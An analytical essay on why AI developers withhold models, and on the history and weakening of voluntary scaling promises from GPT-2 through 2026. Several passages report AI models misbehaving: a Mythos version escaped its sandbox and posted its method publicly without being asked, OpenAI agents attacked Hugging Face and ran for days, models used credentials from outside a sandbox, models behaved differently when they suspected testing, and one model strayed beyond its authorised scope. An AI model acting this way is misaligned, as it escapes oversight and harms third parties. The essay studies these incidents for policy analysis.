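In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several fluent paragraphs. OpenAI described the method in a paper and published the smallest of four versions. It withheld the three larger ones, along with the training data and code, because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said that AI researchers would eventually have to agree on norms for publishing such work.

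In May it switched to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while it watched for misuse:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Outsiders built their own versions before the last stage of the release. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained a copy of the full model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, because he did not want to undermine an early attempt at caution. On 22 August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with about $50,000 of computing time. They argued that many others could do the same and that defenders needed such models to detect fake text. Leahy's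 restraint delayed a public copy by about two months, which fits the unilateralist's curse.

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the largest version probably added little risk. OpenAI's detector recognised the model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that OpenAI released the full model partly because alternatives existed. It quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought in 2019 that the staged release did little because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

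The public had to wait about six months for a model as large as the full GPT-2, but OpenAI's research did not slow down. In May 2020 the company described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Customers sent requests to OpenAI's servers and never received the weights. This let OpenAI monitor how people used the model and cut off abusers, and it also helped the business because OpenAI could charge for access.

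### Norms for publishing research

In November 2018, MIRI had gone further than OpenAI by making secrecy the default for its research. Its staff would publish a result only if they explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI thought research on making AI understandable and controllable might also help others build more capable AI. It also expected its researchers to think more freely if they did not have to worry whether each idea was safe to share. But the policy made it harder for outsiders to judge the work or build on it. In December 2020, MIRI told its supporters that the research push behind the policy had largely failed, so the secrecy probably kept few important capability ideas from anyone.

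Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing a finding helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders only if they can find an effective countermeasure and get it to the people who need it.

In computer security, disclosure usually helps defenders. When a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser, the maker can fix it and send the fix to everyone. Security researchers therefore tend to favour disclosure, often after giving the maker some time. Fake news exploits people's trust, which a software update can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers should not simply copy the norms of computer security, because many harmful uses of AI have no quick remedy. Their argument supports withholding some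 findings, but only if attackers could not easily get them another way, and that condition stopped holding for GPT-2 within months.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and universities, published the guidance *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. It recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers, and that managers review these harms early in a project and praise staff who identify them. It also recommended that conferences and journals consider harm in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. These steps would make researchers more likely to notice a dangerous paper before they publish it. They would do little about a company that keeps a finding to itself, because the finding would never reach a reviewer.

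### The first Claude

Anthropic withheld a model in 2022 and gave a different reason. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it was also careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It released Claude the same month, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

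Most companies that withhold a model worry about what its users might do. Anthropic worried about how other developers would react, so its decision was closer to an attempt to slow capability work. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the public excitement brought a wave of investment in similar products. That wave might have started a few months earlier if Anthropic had released a good chatbot that summer.

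However, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel report in *The Atlantic*'s *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that OpenAI's leaders brought forward their own chatbot after hearing that Anthropic was developing one. A rumour about a withheld model can therefore lead a rival to move faster, just as the silence of American physicists alerted Georgy Flerov to secret work on fission. To avoid this, Anthropic would have had to keep the model's existence secret as well as withhold it from customers.

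Anthropic also made its restraint depend on its rivals. Once others had released similar models, keeping Claude private did little to slow the field and lost Anthropic customers. Releasing Claude at that point was reasonable, but it meant that the first competitor to release a chatbot effectively decided how long Anthropic would hold back.

### Secrecy for safety and for profit

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years.

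A single paper can help a company's rivals a great deal. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT-2 and almost all later language models use. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish (*DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*). Current and former researchers said the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One said they could not imagine Google publishing the transformer paper now.

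Such a delay can slow a competitor that would have used the finding, while Google continues to use it. If every company did the same, each would have to rediscover what the others already knew, and the field might slow down somewhat. But ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, and a competitor that knows a result is possible can often work out how to achieve it.

Commercial secrecy can also hide information that matters for safety. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it feared that publication would look like retaliation. The fact that secrecy slows someone down is therefore weak evidence of restraint. The GPT-4 report would probably have left out much the same details if OpenAI had been thinking only about competitors.

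### What open weights change

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw a model if it turns out to be dangerous. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public. Staged release is much less effective for weights than for access through a company's servers.

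In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weights language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests. Sam Altman wrote that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

Open models limit how long a company can keep a capability scarce by withholding it. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average gap at about three months. The gap can vary a lot between skills, and it covers only released closed models, so open models are further behind the best models inside companies.

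In October 2026, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weights model from China, nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos model at exploiting software flaws, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos six months earlier and had first had models of that class eight months earlier, in February.

Withholding a model may widen this gap because outsiders cannot use it for distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says that some developers illicitly distill Claude (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

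### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws far better than earlier models. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

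Anthropic gave access to Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model first and then make models like Mythos widely available.

This is close to the best case for withholding in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. Few attackers could have obtained an equivalent model immediately, and defenders could distribute fixes. The argument for withholding is much weaker for dangers without a quick remedy, such as help with biological weapons, because a head start helps defenders less.

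Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Even so, a few intruders are less dangerous than millions of potential attackers, and the partners still had time to repair their software.

Amodei says the restriction lasted from February to June. Some of that time would have passed anyway, because companies normally test a model before releasing it. The first general release, as Claude Fable 5, came on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that questions about sensitive topics such as biological weapons and hacking went to an older, weaker model.

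A shortage of chips may also have influenced the decision. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* points out that Anthropic was already struggling to serve its customers and had stopped subscribers from using some outside tools three days before the announcement. The prices are consistent with a shortage, since Mythos Preview was to cost partners $25 per million input tokens once their free credits ran out, and by the autumn customers could use Fable 5.1 for $10. But a shortage would not explain why Anthropic also built special safeguards and gave away up to $100 million worth of use. Anthropic probably held the model back because of both safety and the shortage, and the shortage made it easier to be cautious.

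Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls Mythos the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer delayed general release for fear of harm to society. It also raises the possibility that companies will routinely keep their best models for internal use. Anthropic still used Mythos internally, where earlier versions had caused several incidents. In one test, researchers asked a version to escape from its sandbox and message one of them. It did so, but it also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

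OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and no customer was involved. Withholding a model from customers does not protect anyone from accidents like this, so precautions inside the company matter more than the release date in such cases.

### The other release decisions of 2026

Companies held back several more models, or parts of them, later in the year:

| Model | What the company held back | Stated reason | How long | Use inside the company |
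|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced hacking functions | "Critical" rating for cybersecurity | From September, with no fixed end | Continued, after OpenAI paused some of it in August to tighten controls |
| Muse | Release of Meta's agent | Safety and security | Several months | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | It did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given | Until a successor replaced it in November | Probably restricted by a wider pause at OpenAI |
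| Newer Anthropic models | General release | Safeguards against misuse were not good enough | Announced in November, with no fixed end | Continued, but with limits on one model |

Google also initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). A limited launch is weak evidence of restraint by itself, because companies often limit access at first while they find enough chips or fix faults.

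GPT-6 Astra reached paying customers within days of its launch on 3 September, but the public version refused advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get full access. OpenAI could therefore sell the model for most uses while restricting the most dangerous one. This gives up much less revenue than delaying a whole model, so it is easier to sustain but also does little to slow the company.

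OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company abandoned the planned October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only six to nine weeks after news of the cancellation.

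The successor was also a better product than GPT-6 Astra, the model customers already had. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, expanded monitoring and tightened the filters for dangerous requests. If these changes and further training fixed the problem in GPT-6.1, cancelling that model was a useful precaution. But the cancellation delayed OpenAI's next flagship by no more than about two months, and possibly by only a week or two.

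Anthropic's November hold applies to finished models, and Amodei says it will last until Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Amodei discussed the hold in the same essay as Anthropic's delayed training run, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the hold from the training delay, which affects a model that does not exist yet.

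Anthropic continued to release other models. On 9 November it launched Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reports that they were up to 30% faster than their predecessors and 20% cheaper. Despite their caution, the two companies were still competing for customers. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale that month at the same standard prices as Anthropic's new models, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

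These launches may be consistent with the hold. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had "recently" paused general releases, so the hold may have started after the 9th, or it may cover only more capable models. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, but this does not show that Anthropic had lowered its standards. Anthropic says the safeguards were equally robust and made fewer mistakes.

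Tests of the new models gave mixed evidence that the extra safety work had succeeded. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weak sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, the new models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

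The reasons for all these decisions concern misuse or loss of control. None of the companies said it was withholding a model to avoid speeding up its rivals, as Anthropic had in 2022.

### How a withheld model speeds up research

A company can use a withheld model to write code, plan experiments and analyse results. Suppose a new model makes researchers 1.5 times as fast, and its owner and a rival would both benefit equally from using it. The table gives their progress over four months, in months of work at the old pace:

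| Decision | Owner's progress | Rival's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model and use it internally | 6 | 6 |
| Withhold it from the public but use it internally | 6 | 4 |
| Withhold it from everyone | 4 | 4 |

If the owner is ahead, withholding the model only from the public does not slow the frontier and increases the owner's lead by two months. Only the last option slows the owner down. The example exaggerates the rival's loss if the rival has a similar model, and it leaves out money. A company that does not sell its best model has less revenue to spend on research, but it needs fewer chips to serve customers and can use the spare ones for experiments.

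A company can also use a model it withholds to improve the models it releases. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model still in training. It used Behemoth's outputs to help train Maverick, a smaller model that it released immediately, but it never released Behemoth itself.

The evidence from Mythos is incomplete. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic attributed the gains that had produced Mythos to human researchers, based partly on interviews with them. But any effect of using Mythos itself would take a few more months to appear, as Zvi points out in *Claude Mythos #3*. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic by October and attributed it mostly to AI assistance. That fits the timing, although Anthropic's staff were also using other models by then.

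Anthropic made Fable 5 less useful to outside users for advanced AI development, so that developers with weaker safeguards would benefit less. The restriction could slow other companies, but it also protected Anthropic's position, and Anthropic's own staff could still work with Mythos.

Two later decisions came closer to slowing Anthropic itself. In the essay quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei says the company delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. How much this slowed research depends on how long the limits lasted and which teams they affected, and he gives no figures for either.

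While training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also deliberately kept some research skills that could directly speed up AI development at about the level of Opus 5.5, a model it had released in September. This restricts everyone who uses the new models, including Anthropic's own researchers, unless the company trains a separate version for them.

In the same month, OpenAI made the opposite choice and released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. The release also gave researchers at other companies access to the model.

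## Written promises to stop, and what became of them

OpenAI and Anthropic decided case by case whether to withhold GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos. AI companies have also promised in writing, in advance, to hold back once a dangerous model exists. A company gives up little by making such a promise until keeping it would delay a product or let a rival take the lead.

### The promise to step aside

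OpenAI made the most far-reaching of these promises in its 2018 Charter, which set out principles for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

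Under the clause, OpenAI would give up the race when winning would be worth most. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how likely that rival is to succeed, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. It also has no obligation under the clause while it is ahead. Anthropic is an obvious candidate to count as a safety-conscious project, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has considered invoking the clause for Anthropic or anyone else.

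The clause survived OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. In April 2026 the company published new principles, which put more weight on the economic benefits of AI, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*. A comparison carried by index.vn found that the new principles did not mention stepping aside for a rival. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise.

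### How a capability threshold works

Most later promises depend on what a company's own models can do. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies generally work as follows:

1. The company names a dangerous capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science education to make a biological weapon.
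2. It tests for that capability during training, before release and afterwards. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test could miss a danger that users would later find.
3. It names the safeguards that such a model needs, such as filters for dangerous requests and protection against theft of the weights.
4. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops releasing it, and in some policies also stops developing it.

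Anthropic made the first such promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that this meant pausing development if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time.

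OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated risks from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if the risk was high or lower. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi liked that release and further training had separate thresholds.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind named "critical capability levels" and planned to test models often enough to get an early warning before they reached one. If safeguards were not ready, it would pause development or release, or take other steps such as more precise testing. Allowing those other steps made its promise to stop weaker than Anthropic's.

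That same month, 16 companies from several countries, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The host governments did not set the thresholds or any penalty. METR later counted 12 companies with published policies, so the summit probably helped spread the practice. But a company could avoid ever having to stop by setting its thresholds very high.

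### How rivals entered the text

The early promises were mostly about danger. Over the next two years all three leading companies added conditions about competitors.

In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its safety policy that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. Its reason was that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

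OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. The Decoder reports that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that overall risk does not rise. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that the revised framework divided safety experts. Some praised OpenAI for publishing it, but the revision also removed the old rule against releasing anything above medium risk.

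Such clauses make some sense for weapons risks, because withholding a model that helps people make weapons prevents little harm if anyone can already download a similar one. They are much harder to justify for accidents inside a company, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own agents any less likely to escape. They also make promises less useful for a joint slowdown. A company has less reason to expect restraint from a rival if it knows the rival will weaken its safeguards in response to the company's own carelessness.

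OpenAI promised to say publicly if it used its clause and has not announced any use, so it has probably not relied on the clause openly for any release.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the condition about competitors, once a footnote, central to the policy. Anthropic explains in it that the company had previously promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

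The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI models that could do or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic thinks the industry should be able to make a strong argument that even hostile governments could not steal and misuse such models, that no insider could misuse them, and that the models do not have dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It could finish all of this substantial work and still be unable to make the argument it recommends for everyone.

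Anthropic replaced part of its old promise with two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals that are "not hard commitments" but that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead anyway. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, which matters because much of the recent danger has come from internal use. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model with very strong research abilities and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version.

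Anthropic has met at least one of its Roadmap goals, a useful one that did not require it to stop anything. The goal was to have an internal method for breaking its biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule.

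### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do about "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The promise to delay depends on Anthropic's position in the race and on how careful its rivals are:

| | All relevant rivals can show strong safety | At least one cannot |
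|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | It delays until it can make a strong safety argument | The same, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Anthropic is not clearly ahead | It delays until its protections match theirs | It makes no promise to delay |

The bottom right cell describes a close race against a careless developer, the most dangerous situation in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. This situation is also common if, as Amodei says, leading US companies are only a few months apart. Even the other three cells require clear or strong evidence about rivals' unreleased models or safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack such evidence and have to use its judgement.

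Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic also found that listing exact safeguards for future models was too rigid, because nobody yet knows which tests or protections those models will need.

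The argument about competition is not new, since rivals were just as free to continue in 2023. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind. The change is little evidence of whether Anthropic would have kept its word in that situation, but it shows that a company can withdraw a promise without having broken it.

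Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, listed Anthropic's new policy among recent decisions that made him doubt what the company stood for. He wrote that the policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop if the company cannot provide enough assurance about risk. In an October reply, reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He also pointed to costly safety measures Anthropic had taken, such as strict biological filters that also block legitimate research, which lets competitors win customers by advertising more permissive models.

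His examples are real sacrifices, and they show a company can hold back without having promised to. But they don't fully answer Calvin. Rivals, customers and staff can plan around a promise, whereas they learn about a voluntary sacrifice only when the company makes it. And if every company adopted Anthropic's appendix, none would have to hold back first in a close race.

An honest weak promise may still be better than a strong one that nobody expects the company to keep. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic goes ahead mainly because its competitors are just as dangerous, it must at least say so in its Risk Report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must then approve the report, whereas the ordinary procedure requires approval only from the chief executive and one other officer.

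### The threshold Anthropic says it has reached

In a prospectus filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its new policy's threshold for AI research, which by then concerned AI assistance doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic read the rule cautiously by declaring the threshold met before any released model had clearly met it.

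Twenty days later Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. Mathur reports that Amodei called the delay a proactive step, taken because the company had raised the safety standards a run must meet before it starts. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix about competitors, so Anthropic may have been keeping its promise there to wait while clearly ahead. The delay could equally have been a separate decision by the same executives. If Anthropic named the clause it was acting under, outsiders could check whether it also followed that clause's conditions for resuming.

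### OpenAI's rules after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's framework came closest to stopping development in August 2026, when early tests suggested that the company's unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the only level that requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that this finding and the attack on Hugging Face made stronger safeguards urgent. OpenAI paused some training that month. Because the two events happened within weeks of each other, it is hard to say whether the threshold alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

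Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped had not been monitored at all, and that OpenAI immediately began requiring detailed monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power. On the same chips, a run that would have taken ten weeks would take about twelve. A technical requirement like this can slow a company on every run without anyone declaring an emergency.

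On 28 September OpenAI went further, proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

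A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which must stop work unless it can show that the work is safe enough. Poor evidence should therefore hold up work, whereas a poor test under a simple threshold policy lets work continue because no danger has been found. Anthropic had moved towards safety cases in 2024, when it began to require an argument that a model was well below a threshold instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

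Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what such an argument looks like. To argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, Anthropic defends eight claims. They include:

- the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly
- the expected harm from their known faults is low
- severe hidden faults that affect all their behaviour are very unlikely
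- monitoring would probably catch many of the remaining problems

The claim about hidden faults rests on four arguments, two of which support only the conclusion that such faults are "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not all depend on the same assumption. Readers can check for a shared assumption because the company published its arguments as well as its verdict. According to Zvi, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

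A safety case for training a model is harder to write than one for releasing it, because the model does not exist yet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes development decisions as a possible use for safety cases, but a company has to base its case for training on earlier models and the strength of its containment. New abilities that appear during training could undermine both arguments. OpenAI admits that its arguments are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation, and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

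By November OpenAI had put part of the proposal into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and frontier training takes place without live internet access. At the end of that month, Altman and Brockman proposed extending this principle to the whole industry.

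| Promise | Trigger | Who judges | Escape clause | Known use | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018): stop competing and assist | A safety-minded rival close to AGI | OpenAI | Details left to case-by-case agreements | None | Online in June, but missing from the April principles |
| Anthropic's policy (2023): no training or release without safeguards | A model reaches a threshold | Anthropic | Could lower safeguards if a rival was reckless (from 2024) | Extra safeguards in 2025, no known pause | Replaced in February |
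| Anthropic's version 3.0 (2026): delay in some competitive situations | A "highly capable" model | Chief executive and one officer, sometimes also the board and trust | Ends if the lead is lost and a rival is careless | Research threshold declared met in November; link to the later delay unclear | In force, with revisions |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023): safeguards before release, and at the top level during development | "High" or "Critical" capability | OpenAI | May adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system (from 2025) | "Critical" level in August, alongside a pause | Under revision since August |
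| Google DeepMind's framework (2024): safeguards, or a possible hold | A critical capability level | Google's own councils | May depend on what other developers do (from 2025) | No known pause | In use |
| Seoul commitments (2024): no development or release if the risk is intolerable | Each company's own threshold | Each company | Companies set the thresholds | None | Voluntary |

### Who decides whether a promise applies

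A company that promises to stop also judges when that promise applies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own goals, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune (2026), that these safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked by themselves for days, which seems to meet even OpenAI's narrower reading.

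OpenAI's interpretation may have been sincere, and rules about new technology will always contain ambiguous phrases. But OpenAI stood to lose from the stricter reading, and it also decided which reading applied. A court or regulator would at least have made that decision without a product of its own to launch.

Anthropic has the same problem. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether its risk assessments are adequate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder. The Long-Term Benefit Trust provides some independence because it can appoint four of the seven directors, but all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first.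 Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control.

### Changing the text before it binds

A company can also weaken a promise shortly before it has to keep it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it gave the model stronger protections, as it had promised, because it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for biological weapons. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security part of that standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against certain sophisticated insiders.

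Revisions have become more frequent. By its own list, Anthropic published five versions of the policy in the 29 months up to February 2026 and four more by 8 July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, so critics can object to the changes but cannot block them.

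Frequent revision can be reasonable. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule that called for testing every three months, because it forced teams to keep running evaluations instead of improving them. The NIH also relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA several times, mostly because experiments showed less danger than scientists had feared. Anthropic, by contrast, weakened its central promise in February 2026 because its competitors might not make the same one, while the danger from its models was growing. A delay of perhaps six months between announcing a weaker rule and applying it would let companies learn from experience and still stop them from rewriting a promise just before a launch.

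### What the policies left behind

Defenders of these policies can reply that a promise to stop can be useful even if it stops nothing. To keep its promise, a company has to build tests for dangerous capabilities, hire people to run them and give someone the authority to delay a release. Anthropic counts the pressure this put on its teams among its policy's successes. Its safety staff were running such tests in 2025 when they gave a warning that delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI could recognise Astra as a possible "Critical" model in August 2026 because it had defined that level years earlier and had a team measuring progress towards it.

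This is the best argument for the policies, though the companies might have built some of these tests anyway. They need to know what their models can do to sell them, and an accident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack would have prompted an investigation under any policy. The tests also missed things. OpenAI had a detailed framework in July and still did not monitor the model that escaped.

GovAI traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act to these policies. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change. Developers can still weaken their frameworks, but the state can now fine them if they fail to meet any of these requirements.

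Both companies have responded by writing separate documents on legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) says that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how it meets legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent contains no binding provisions on internal use of its models. If he is right, the law gives regulators little power over internal use, the stage at which the most serious incidents of 2026 took place.

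## The training pauses of 2026

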